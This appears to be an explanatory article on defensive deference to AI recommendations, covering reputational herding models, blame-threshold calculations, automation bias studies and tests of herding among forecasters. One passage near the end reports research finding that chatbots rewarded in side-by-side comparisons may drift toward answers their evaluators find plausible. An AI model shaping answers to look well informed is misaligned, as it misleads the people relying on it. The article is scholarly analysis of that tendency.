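# Reputational herding and defensive deference to AI recommendations

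## What is defensive deference to an AI recommendation?

Defensive deference means following a recommendation that one believes is probably wrong, because following it is safer for oneself. The problem can arise wherever a professional makes decisions with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and answers to someone else for the results. Doctors, for example, answer to juries and hospital managers, and elected judges answer to voters. Research on defensive deference draws on the economics of experts who care about their reputations and on the psychology of how people use automated aids. Hospitals, courts and lawmakers commonly keep a person in charge of the final decision so that she can catch the system's errors, but this safeguard fails if she notices an error and follows the recommendation anyway.

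Suppose software marks a brain bleed on a CT scan and advises the team to treat the case as an emergency, but the radiologist thinks the spot is a harmless calcification. If she reports that and is right, the patient avoids more scans and a day of worry, and hardly anyone will notice. If she is wrong, the patient may suffer brain damage, and a lawyer may later find proof that the software had marked the bleed. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on the stresses of the job, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who directs a laboratory on radiology, psychology and law at Brown University, says radiologists have reason not to contradict the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and patients then face extra tests and anxiety.

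### The terms

A recommendation is an AI system's explicit advice to take a particular action. A prediction or risk score alone, such as "62% probability of a bleed", leaves the choice of action to the reader. The distinction can blur in practice, since a doctor may read a high risk score as advice to order a test, as McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A professional follows a recommendation when she decides in line with it and overrides it when she decides against it.

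Her private signal is what she knows about the case that neither the AI nor the evaluator knows, such as how the patient spoke and moved at the bedside. The evaluator is whoever judges her afterwards, whether an employer, a jury, a voter, a client or the labour market. Evaluators usually see the outcome and the file, but they do not see how sure she was.

Career concerns are the wish to appear capable to evaluators because future pay or position depends on it. The economist Bengt Holmström gave the idea its standard form in 1982. Employers cannot observe a manager's ability, so they infer it from results and set later pay accordingly. This gives the manager a reason to produce good results now, even without a bonus. The wish to appear capable can also distort an expert's decisions.

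People made defensive choices long before AI. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, define a defensive decision as one in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses a second-best option for self-protection. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component, and the average was 2.5. About 80% of the managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% reported at least five. These are self-reports, and because superiors passed the invitation to their own subordinates, Artinger and colleagues suspect that the true rate is higher.

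One of their examples comes close to the AI case. Managers who have already made up their minds hire a consulting firm so that it can take the blame if the plan fails. Another of their examples shows that defensiveness differs from caution. An investment manager thinks an asset is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying, so he protects himself by taking more risk. A doctor could likewise defer defensively to an AI that advises sending a patient home.

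### Behaviour that looks the same from outside

A hospital's log may show that the radiologist followed the flag but not why. She may have deferred sincerely, meaning that she followed the recommendation because she believed it was probably right. Sincere deference is often the correct response to a good tool. Suppose she puts the chance of a bleed at 40% before she sees the AI's output, and the tool correctly classifies 95% of scans with a bleed and 95% of scans without one. If its errors are unrelated to hers, then by Bayes' rule the flag should raise her estimate to about 93%, and she is right to set aside her first impression.

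She may also never have doubted the recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The readings had no clinical consequences, so fear of a lawsuit probably doesn't explain the drop. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but doesn't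 measure how often they go wrong at work.

Defensive deference differs from automation bias because it is deliberate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional. The difference matters for regulation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias that the Act names. A reminder may help someone who has stopped checking the AI's recommendations, but it doesn't help a radiologist who has checked a recommendation, disagrees with it and fears the consequences of overriding it.

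*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which it is optimal for people to act independently of their private signals. It can therefore happen without fear or carelessness. For example, Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, and each sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals. Ann follows her signal. If Bob's signal contradicts her choice, he is indifferent and tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she adopts even when her own is unfavourable. If signals are right 70% of the time, she still puts the chance that adopting is correct at about 57%. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so their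 private signals never reach later people.

Carol sincerely thinks that adopting is probably right. She is also close to indifferent, so a little new evidence can end a cascade, which is why Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile. A radiologist could be in Carol's position if two colleagues had already accepted the flag and she could see their decisions but not their reasoning.

One way to tell these behaviours apart is to record confidentially what the professional believes after seeing the recommendation and compare it with what she then does. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, elicited beliefs for this purpose. Another method is to hold information fixed and change what people gain by agreeing. Hung and Plott, in *Information Cascades*, ran some cascade experiments that rewarded participants for being right themselves,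 and others that used majority-rule and conformity-rewarding schemes. If people move towards the crowd when only the reward has changed, information cannot explain the move.

| Behaviour | Belief after seeing the recommendation | Change that should reduce following |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive deference | The AI is probably wrong | Evaluators never learn what the AI advised |
| Sincere deference | The AI is probably right, on the evidence | The tool proves less accurate than she thought |
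| Automation bias | The AI is right, with contrary evidence ignored | She must read the case before the AI's output appears |
| Information cascade | The common choice is probably right, given earlier decisions | She sees the evidence behind those decisions |

Hiding the AI's advice from evaluators does not, by itself, cleanly test for defensive deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias also appears to vary with accountability, so a professional whom nobody can blame may be less careful about checking the advice as well as less afraid to override it. Counting overrides is not enough either. An override rate near zero may reflect uncritical acceptance, as Sánchez observes, but it may also reflect an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree.

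*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports an experiment that recorded both beliefs and actions. In it, 372 Danish primary care doctors read descriptions of patients with a suspected urinary tract infection. They gave a diagnosis and a treatment decision, saw a test result, and then answered again. Some saw the result as an AI prediction and others as a familiar urine dipstick test with the same accuracy. Doctors shifted their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. After a negative result, they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics if it came from the AI.

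Judging by their recorded beliefs, the doctors gave the AI's negative results too little weight. This is a simpler explanation for their prescriptions than a wish to protect themselves in case they missed an infection, which the prescriptions alone might have suggested. The experiment does not test defensive deference, because the tool gave predictions without advice and the patients were hypothetical. Adding a recommendation and an evaluator to the same design would make it such a test.

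Even good records will leave some cases unclear. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a systematic review of qualitative studies, reports that several clinicians thought defensive and legitimate motives coexisted, and that deciding which came first might be a matter of judgement.

### The blame threshold

A short calculation shows how much blame can make a professional's decision differ from what she believes is right. Let q be the probability she assigns to the AI being right, given its recommendation and her private signal. Let F be the blame she faces if she follows the AI and is wrong, and D the blame if she overrides it and is wrong. The blame asymmetry is D − F.

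If she follows, she makes a mistake when the AI is wrong, so her expected blame is (1 − q)F. If she overrides, she makes a mistake when the AI is right, so her expected blame is qD. She therefore overrides only if

qD < (1 − q)F, or equivalently q < F/(F + D).

When D equals F, the threshold is 1/2, and she follows the AI only if she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. When D is three times F, the threshold falls to 1/4. If she is 60% sure that the AI is wrong, then q = 0.4, and her expected blame is 0.6F for following and 1.2F for overriding, so she follows. She overrides only when she is more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong. The distortion can also favor overriding. If D is half of F, the threshold rises to 2/3, and she overrides the AI even when she thinks it is 60% likely to be right.

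Only the ratio of D to F matters, so doubling every penalty doesn't change the threshold. This no longer holds if the professional also cares about the patient. If she attaches a personal cost c to either kind of mistake, the threshold becomes (c + F)/(2c + F + D). With c equal to F and D three times F, the threshold is 1/3 instead of 1/4, and raising both penalties in proportion would move it back towards 1/4.

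The benchmark of 1/2 is right only if both kinds of mistake harm the patient equally, and in the case of the brain bleed they do not. If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the best threshold for the patient is 1/10. A radiologist who is 80% sure that the flag is wrong should then still order the scan, even if she has no defensive motive.

McLaughlin and Spiess model a judge or doctor choosing between a safe action and a risky one, where the two possible mistakes cause unequal harm. The harm of playing it safe needlessly is c₁, the harm of a risk that goes wrong is c₂, and the extra personal loss when that risk was taken against the machine's advice is Δ. After a recommendation to play it safe, the professional takes the risk only if she puts the chance of a bad outcome at or below c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With harms of 1 and 9, an extra loss of 9 lowers this threshold from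 10% to about 5%. Her deference is defensive when her estimate falls between the two thresholds, because she then plays it safe only to avoid the extra loss.

Their simplest example also lets us calculate the harm. The professional and the machine each see an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Suppose the machine recommends the safe action whenever its number exceeds one half, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. A professional with no fear of blame overrides a safe recommendation when her own number is a quarter or less, and she errs in 12.5% of the cases with such a recommendation. When D is three times F, she overrides only at an eighth or less, and she errs in 15.6%. Bad outcomes from overriding fall from 6.3% of these cases to 1.6%, so an evaluator who notices only bad outcomes would think her work had improved,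 but needless safe actions rise from 6.3% to 14.1%.

The calculation also leaves out credit for a correct override. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2021) show in theory and confirm in a laboratory experiment that possible punishment encourages conformity and possible reward encourages its opposite. If the credit is worth C, the threshold becomes (F + C)/(F + C + D). When D is three times F, credit worth twice F restores the threshold to 1/2.

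### Where the blame comes from

Whether D is larger than F is an empirical question, and the people involved disagree about it. *Explainability matters* (2025), an analysis of liability rules in health care, concludes that following the machine appears safer from a purely legal point of view. Penn State describes earlier work in which mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI than for disagreeing with it.

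Yet following an AI recommendation also carries risks. Clinicians in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI that prescribes drugs, most feared being held liable for the AI's mistakes. An interviewee in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) thought that judges might avoid AI tools because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" in a later election. For such a judge, F may exceed D, in which case the calculation predicts that the judge will override the AI too often. Shefali Patil, a management scholar interviewed in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, says that doctors must explain why they rejected advice that was right and also answer for following advice that was wrong.

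Professionals act on the blame they expect, and their expectations may be inaccurate. A physician in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how a written record of accepting or rejecting a recommendation would affect liability. Someone in that position can defer defensively even if no jury would have punished them for rejecting the recommendation.

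The threshold calculation takes F and D as given. In economists' reputational models, evaluators assign blame by revising their opinion of a professional's ability once they learn what she did and what the truth was. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of such models, describes a 1990 result by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein. If able experts all receive the same signals, an expert who repeats a predecessor's view despite private evidence against it can share the blame when both prove wrong. In these models, D depends on what evaluators think an able professional would have done with the same advice. A jury learns little about a radiologist's ability from one failed override if able radiologists often override the software, but the same override counts heavily against her if they almost never do.

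## Why would an expert who cares about reputation ignore her own evidence?

An expert who contradicts someone else's earlier opinion can look less able, sometimes even when she turns out to be right. Economists call it reputational herding when she sets aside her own evidence for this reason and matches the others. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) introduced the standard model to explain why company managers copy each other's investments against their own information.

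### Two experts who decide in turn

Two managers face the same investment, which will turn out good or bad. Each manager is either able or not, and neither knows which. If both are able, they receive the same private signal, which is informative but can mislead them both. In *Reputational Herding*, her lecture slides on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes the able as people who "observe a piece of the same truth". Anyone who is not able receives noise. The first manager decides, the second watches and then decides, and later everyone learns whether the investment was good. Evaluators then revise their opinion of each manager, and the managers care only about that opinion.

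Suppose good and bad investments are equally common and half of all managers are able. An able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and any other manager's is right 50% of the time, so the first manager's signal is right 65% of the time. If evaluators assume he follows his signal, they put the probability that he is able at 0.62 when his decision proves right and 0.29 when it proves wrong. That probability averages 0.50 if he follows his signal and 0.40 if he goes against it, so he follows it.

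The second manager's position differs because evaluators can compare her with the first. Imagine 1,600 pairs of managers who all face a good investment, with 400 pairs for each combination of ability. If everyone acts on their signals, the pairs divide as follows.

| Outcome | Both able | Only second able | Only first able | Neither able | Chance that the second is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
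| Both right | 320 | 160 | 160 | 100 | 480/740 = 0.65 |
| Only the second right | 0 | 160 | 40 | 100 | 160/300 = 0.53 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 120/260 = 0.46 |
| Only the second wrong | 0 | 40 | 160 | 100 | 40/300 = 0.13 |

Two able managers never disagree, which explains the zeros. Any disagreement therefore proves that at least one is not able, and the outcome suggests which one. A shared mistake is much weaker evidence of low ability, because one misleading signal can reach every able manager. The second manager's standing falls only from 0.50 to 0.46 if both managers are wrong, but to 0.13 if she alone is wrong. Scharfstein and Stein call this effect "sharing the blame".

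Now suppose the first manager invests and the second manager's signal is bad. The two signals cancel, so she puts the chance that the investment is good at 50%. If she copies him, she can expect the average of 0.65 and 0.46, or about 0.56. If she acts on her own signal, she can expect the average of 0.53 and 0.13, or 0.33. She therefore copies him instead of acting honestly on her own signal.

Evaluators can work this out too. Once they expect her to copy whatever she has seen, they learn nothing about her from her decision, and their opinion of her stays at 0.50. Honest reporting would also give her 0.50 on average, so she gains nothing from herding. Dissenting would still hurt her reputation, because evaluators who read her dissent as honest would lower their opinion of her to 0.33.

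The four numbers also imply a blame threshold like the one in the previous section. If evaluators judged an expert by this table, she would contradict the first opinion only when she was at least 88% sure it was wrong. In the example she is 50% sure, so she is not yet acting against her beliefs, though she may be acting against her employer's interests. If a good investment earns 2 and a bad one loses 3, investing at even odds has an expected loss of 0.5, yet she invests.

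### Do able experts have to think alike?

Scharfstein and Stein believed that their result required able managers to make the same mistakes. If managers' signals were independent, evaluators would judge the second manager only on whether she was right, rating her 0.62 if she was and 0.29 if she wasn't. When her signal contradicted the first manager's decision, she would have even odds of being right whether or not she copied it, so she would have no reason to copy.

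Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this tie is a coincidence in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment published in the same journal in 2000. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that a manager learns nothing about her own ability from her signal alone, which holds in the symmetric example only if good and bad investments are equally likely. Suppose instead that 55% of investments are good. After the first manager invests, a second manager with a bad signal again puts the chance of a good investment at 55%. Investing is more likely to prove right than not investing, so she expects 0.47 from copying and 0.43 from honesty, and she copies even though the signals are independent.

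This second manager, however, thinks the first decision was probably right. As Ottaviani and Sørensen point out, with independent two-valued signals and equal stakes, reputational herding produces the same decisions as an information cascade. So the comment shows that herding can happen under broader conditions, but much of the added herding is hard to tell from sincere deference. Reputational herding and sincere deference lead to different decisions when stakes are unequal, because an expert who wants to be right as often as possible ignores how serious each mistake is.

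Shared signals can even lead a manager to repeat a decision she knows is wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a case in which some signals are conclusive. Suppose such proof reaches able managers 20% of the time and others 15% of the time. The first manager has invested on a misleading signal, and the second has proof that the investment is bad. If the second manager acts on her proof, evaluators put the chance that she is able at 0.41, because two able managers would have received the same signal. If she also invests, they put it at 0.51, so she invests. She would act on the proof if signals were independent, or if proof were a clearer sign of talent, for instance if it reached able managers 40% of the time and others still 15%.

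None of the experts described so far knows her own ability. Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, studied stock analysts who do know theirs. He showed that analysts tend to publish forecasts closer to prior expectations than their information warrants, and to repeat forecasts that others have already announced. In his model, the imitators are the weaker analysts. A strong analyst has more reason to trust her own information when it conflicts with other forecasts, so dissent can signal ability.

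Ottaviani and Sørensen's comment gives a formula for how much experts must know about their own talent before herding ends, when each has a private hint about it. If half of all experts are able and the able all receive the same signal, a promising expert, meaning one with a favorable hint, contradicts her predecessors only if her chance of being able is above two in three. If able experts instead have independent signals that are right 80% of the time, a 55% chance is enough. Once promising experts exceed the threshold, some unpromising ones also contradict their predecessors to pass as promising. This is anti-herding, or moving further from the common view than one's evidence warrants, which forecasting contests can also encourage.

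### Why experts cannot report everything they know

An expert can herd even when no other expert has spoken before her. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies a single adviser who receives a private signal, makes a report and is judged once the truth is known. In the simplest version, with two possible truths, two possible signals and the numbers used above, she reports honestly only if the evaluator initially gives each possible truth a probability between 35% and 65%. Outside that range, one answer is more likely to be right whatever signal she receives, so she always gives that answer and nobody learns anything from her.

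When evidence comes in degrees, as most does, an expert who cares about her reputation will almost never report it exactly. Suppose an analyst must estimate a company's profit. Everyone expects about 100, but her own research points to 120. If she gives the two equal weight, her best estimate is 110. If evaluators believe that analysts report their raw findings, they will think more highly of analysts whose findings turn out to be close to the truth. She therefore wants to claim that her research pointed to 110, her best guess at the truth. But evaluators who expect this will infer from a report of 110 that her research pointed to 120, which gives her a reason to shade her report again. In the version of the model with bell-shaped uncertainty, she can credibly report only whether her research pointed above or below 100. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, describe this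 as conveying the direction but not the intensity of what the expert knows.

Experts lean towards the expected answer in these examples because evaluators tend to attribute extreme reports to noise. Rational evaluators allow for this lean and are not fooled, but they cannot recover the lost detail. The person taking the advice therefore decides with less information, and future employers learn less about which experts are able. Ottaviani and Sørensen found special cases in which experts still report honestly. In one, the expert's signal is either perfect or worthless, so any answer other than the honest one is certain to be less convincing. In another, nobody has any prior expectation about the question.

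A laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, supports two parts of this theory. Participants who wanted to appear well informed told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, and also when evaluators assumed they always told the truth. The experiment also produced two patterns that standard theory does not predict.

The result also depends on what the evaluator does with her opinion. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) replaces an evaluator who only forms an opinion with a judge who must choose between two speakers. One speaker knows the truth, the other knows nothing, and the judge has rough knowledge of her own. In the equilibrium that serves the judge best, the informed speaker tells the truth. The judge first rejects any claim that her own knowledge rules out. If both claims survive, she favours the more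 extreme one. This removes the advantage of a safe, moderate answer, which would otherwise be more likely to pass her check. If she chose between surviving claims at random, the pull towards the expected answer would return.

An employer choosing between two consultants is in roughly this judge's position, but a jury deciding whether one radiologist was negligent is not, because the jury isn't choosing between two speakers.

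### Experts with more to lose

An expert's existing reputation can also change how much evidence she needs before recommending a risky option. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, modelled an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one, such as a conservative treatment or an innovative procedure. The safe option reveals nothing about her, but if her client takes the risky one, everyone sees whether it succeeds. A success adds G to her standing and a failure takes away L, so she recommends the risky option only if she puts the chance of success at or above L/(G + L).

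For example, suppose evaluators expect risky advice to succeed 90% of the time when it comes from able experts and 50% of the time when it comes from others. If they think an expert is 50% likely to be able, a success raises that estimate by 14 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 33, so she needs a 70% chance of success to avoid an expected loss of reputation. For a star whom they think 90% likely to be able, a success raises the estimate by only 4 points and a failure lowers it by 26, so she needs an 86% chance.

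Lukyanov and Vlasova's result that experts become more cautious as their reputation rises holds if the loss from failure grows relative to the gain from success, and they give a counterexample in which it does not. They also assume that safe advice leaves an expert's reputation unchanged, although evaluators who knew her decision rule could learn something from her choosing it. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) is a many-period version with surgery as its main application, and it adds another reason for caution. Clients work harder to carry out a trusted expert's advice, so if it still fails, the failure is stronger evidence against the expert.

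If following an AI reveals little about a doctor, then overriding it resembles the risky option, and the most respected doctors would need the strongest evidence to override. Trueman's model suggests that doctors who privately know they are good would need weaker evidence. A senior doctor may be both highly respected and privately aware that she is good, so we can't predict who will defer from seniority alone.

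### When the first expert is an AI

An AI can take the first manager's place in this model. A radiologist sees the AI's recommendation and her own private signal before deciding. As before, half of radiologists are able, and the rest get signals no better than coin flips. If evaluators think able radiologists always get the same signal as the AI, they expect able radiologists always to agree with it and the others to agree half the time. Among 100 radiologists, 50 able ones and 25 others would agree, so agreement raises the evaluators' belief that a radiologist is able from 1/2 to 2/3, and disagreement lowers it to zero.

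Whether she turns out to be right doesn't affect her reputation. Evaluators don't blame her for agreeing with the AI when both are wrong, because an able radiologist would have made the same mistake, and they put it down to luck when she disagrees and is right. This is harsher than the original model, where a dissenter who proved right kept a reputation of 0.53 because the first manager might have been the weak one. Here, a radiologist who cared only about reputation would never override the AI, however strong her evidence. As in the original model, she always follows, and evaluators who expect this learn nothing about her.

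Few evaluators would hold such an extreme belief, but a weaker one can have much the same effect. In the next table, the AI is right 80% of the time. An able radiologist receives the same signal as the AI in some fraction of cases, and a separate signal that is also right 80% of the time in the rest. The middle columns show how likely evaluators think it is that a radiologist is able, if they expect her to report honestly and cannot see how sure she was.

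| Able radiologists share the AI's signal | Follows, AI right | Follows, AI wrong | Overrides, AI wrong | Overrides, AI right | How sure she must be that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 50% |
| In 20% of cases | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 73% |
| In 50% of cases | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.17 | No certainty is enough |
| Always | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | No certainty is enough |

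Once evaluators assume more than about 38% overlap between the AI and a radiologist, she looks better for sharing the AI's mistake than for correcting it. They are more likely to assume high overlap when both work from the same scan or file. If she has examined the patient and the evaluator knows that the AI has not, the evaluator can attribute her disagreement to what she learned from the examination. Evaluators may even think that able professionals notice what the AI misses, and the incentive can then reverse. For instance, in a model by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, less skilled experts reject correct AI advice to look skilled.

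The lean towards the expected answer also carries over, even when the signals are entirely separate. Suppose that bleeds and harmless spots are equally common among these scans. If the AI reports no bleed, the chance of a bleed falls to 20%. That puts the evaluator's belief well outside the range in which a radiologist of unknown ability would report honestly. If her own signal points to a bleed, the chance rises only to 32%, so "no bleed" is still more likely to be right. But if a missed bleed is three times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the patient should have another scan whenever the chance is above 25%. She sincerely agrees with the AI, so nobody learns of the evidence that should have changed the treatment.

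A human colleague who speaks first may shade his opinion to protect his career. An AI has no career, but training can create a similar pressure. Hörner and Onuchic apply their model to chatbots that people compare side by side, where the reward goes to the answer that seems better informed. They find that an uninformed chatbot may drift towards answers that its evaluator finds plausible. Agreeing with an AI still protects the radiologist, even though the AI has no reputation of its own. Managers who hire consultants as scapegoats need someone else to take the blame, but she does not. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a shared mistake is safer because it reveals little about the person who made it.

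Evaluators can also measure an AI's accuracy on thousands of past cases, which they can rarely do for a colleague. A good result makes disagreeing with the AI riskier. In the two-manager example, raising the chance that the first manager is able from 50% to 90% cuts the second manager's reputation from 0.53 to 0.26 when only the second manager is right. A known weakness makes disagreement safer. If tests show that the software often mistakes calcifications for bleeds, a radiologist who overrides it on a calcification can point to those tests. An overall accuracy figure would not help her in this way, because it doesn't show which kinds of case the software handles badly.

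Finally, the second manager's silence affects one investment, while the same AI software may lead radiologists in hundreds of hospitals to keep similar doubts to themselves. Its wide use also makes it possible to test evaluators' belief that only less able radiologists disagree with the AI, and that they do so at random. If that were true, overrides would be right just 20% of the time, which is the AI's error rate. A hospital that found 60% of overrides to be right would know that the belief was false. But if every radiologist already follows the AI because of that belief, the hospital will have no overrides to count.

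## Do professional forecasters stay near the consensus or break away from it?

Whether professional forecasters stay near the consensus (the average of all the forecasts) depends largely on who judges them and how. Young fund managers stay close to their peers, stock analysts' earnings forecasts tend to land too far from the consensus, and some economists who run their own firms stray far from it. These professions are useful for testing the reputational models because they leave records that hospitals and courts usually lack. An economist publishes a forecast under her own name, anyone can compare it with the consensus, and a statistics office later announces the true figure. Researchers can also trace who kept their jobs.

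The main studies predate modern AI tools, so the consensus has to stand in for an AI's recommendation. Like such a recommendation, it is visible to everyone and few people can beat it. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) compared 38 firms' forecasts of US economic growth with the consensus in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Between 1977 and 1995, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the firms, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period and ten in the second, but none beat it in both. A forecaster who wanted only to be accurate could have copied the consensus, yet many firms departed from it year after year.

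### Why similar forecasts do not prove herding

Forecasters often publish similar numbers, but that alone doesn't show they are herding. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, count behaviour as herding only if people influence one another, directly or indirectly. If ten economists cut their forecasts because of the same employment report, they are responding to the news rather than to each other.

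Cautious forecasts don't prove herding either. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) plotted the growth forecasts that *Business Week* printed for 1972 to 2004 against actual growth, and the forecasts varied less. Honest forecasters should produce this pattern. For instance, the analyst in the previous section expected a profit of 100 and found evidence pointing to 120, so her honest forecast was 110. If the profit is 120, honest analysts like her will forecast 110 on average, and they will all look too cautious afterwards even though none of them copied the others.

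To detect herding, then, a researcher has to compare forecasts with what the forecasters believed, and those beliefs are private.

### The overshooting test

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, found a way round this problem for stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Their test uses the outcome to infer whether analysts moved too far from the consensus or not far enough. It has three steps:

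1. Take the forecasts that were above the consensus when the analysts issued them, and find the share that proved higher than actual earnings.
2. Take the forecasts that were below the consensus, and find the share that proved lower than actual earnings.
3. Average the two shares.

An analyst who reports her best estimate should be too high about as often as too low, so the average should be 50%. If analysts move their forecasts towards the consensus, the actual figure will usually be further from the consensus than they forecast, and the average will fall below 50%. If they exaggerate their differences from the consensus, the average will rise above 50%.

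Averaging the two sides protects the test from surprises that affect all companies. Suppose analysts exaggerate, and 60% of forecasts on each side of the consensus overshoot. If an unexpected recession then cuts all companies' earnings, perhaps 75% of the high forecasts prove too high and only 45% of the low ones prove too low, but the average is still 60%. Averaging cancels out general optimism in much the same way, which matters because analysts have a separate motive to be optimistic. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a better job.

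Bernhardt and colleagues found no support for herding. Analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their own information by economically large amounts, though the bias was smaller when they had more information. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, applied the same test in Germany and also found anti-herding. Gemmi and Valchev (2021), in *Public Information and Survey Expectations*, used another method and similarly found that individual forecasters react too strongly to private information and too weakly to public information.

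These results show that forecasts are too far from the consensus, but not why. An analyst may exaggerate on purpose, or she may believe her forecast because she overrates her own research. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could also explain why forecasters put so little weight on the consensus. Gemmi and Valchev show that their findings fit rational forecasters who report something other than what they believe, but an overconfident forecaster would also put too much weight on private information.

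The test can also miss one kind of reputational distortion. Experts who report only the direction of their evidence, as in the previous section's model of a single adviser, give vague forecasts that don't lean systematically towards the consensus. These forecasts would score close to 50%, as honest ones would.

Other tests do find herding among analysts. *Do financial analysts herd?* predicts from theory that, as more analysts cover a company, their forecasts will bunch more tightly if they gain by resembling one another and spread out if they gain by standing apart. Its evidence from a large database of earnings forecasts supports an incentive to herd. This conflicts with the usual strategic explanation of Bernhardt and colleagues' result, and nobody has clearly settled the disagreement.

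Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied the ratings that tell investors whether to buy or sell a stock. If analysts are reluctant to leave the consensus, an analyst who does leave it must have strong evidence, and investors should react more. Stock prices did move more when an analyst's new rating was further from the consensus. The results may differ from those for earnings forecasts partly because ratings are harder to check. A company announces its earnings on a known date, so everyone can see which analyst was closest, but no comparable announcement shows whether a "buy" rating was right.

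### Prizes for being right when others are wrong

Contests can explain why a forecaster would move away from a consensus that she knows is probably right. Suppose ten forecasters compete for one prize, which those who are right split equally. They all know that the consensus has a 60% chance of being right and that the only alternative has a 40% chance. If everyone forecasts the consensus, each expects 6% of the prize on average, because she has a 60% chance of winning a tenth of it. A lone dissenter expects 40% on average, because she keeps the whole prize whenever she is right.

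Others then have a reason to join her, but each new dissenter reduces the gain from dissenting. Once four of the ten dissent, all ten expect 0.10, and a fifth dissenter would expect only 0.08. The four dissenters are making a forecast they believe is probably wrong. A newspaper reader would see the forecasters split six to four, even though all ten agree about the odds.

In Laster and colleagues' model, if forecasters care only about publicity, and those who are right share it, the number choosing each outcome is proportional to its probability. Forecasters bunch more closely around the most likely outcome if employers also pay for accuracy.

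In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest model, each forecaster also has private evidence, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest. Her honest best estimate is the most likely to be right, but moving slightly away from it reduces her accuracy very little. Because her rivals cluster around the expected value, moving slightly further from that value leaves her with noticeably less competition. She therefore exaggerates in the direction of her own evidence.

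The next table applies their formulas to the analyst who expected 100 and found evidence pointing to 120, assuming that both sources are equally reliable and that the contest has very many entrants. The last column gives the score each motive would produce in the overshooting test.

| What she wants | Weight on her own evidence | Her forecast | Overshooting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To look well informed to evaluators who assume she is honest | 25% | 105 | 35% |
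| To be as accurate as possible | 50% | 110 | 50% |
| To win the contest | 62% | 112 | 57% |

A contest obscures less information than this may suggest, because a reader who knows that the analyst is competing can work out from her forecast of 112 that her evidence pointed to 120. A reader can't do the same with a yes-or-no decision, since moderate and strong evidence may lead to the same answer.

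Ottaviani and Sørensen find that exaggeration also requires a common expectation for rivals to cluster around, and that contestants would otherwise report honestly. They show that both distortions disappear if the evaluator commits in advance to judging each forecaster only by the size of her error. Evaluators seldom do this in practice. The *Wall Street Journal* has rewarded the most accurate participant in its survey with an article, and the publisher of *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* has honoured its annual winner at a dinner. Laster and colleagues note that the press has little reason to embarrass the worst performers, who might stop taking part. A bold forecaster can therefore win a lot of attention at little risk.

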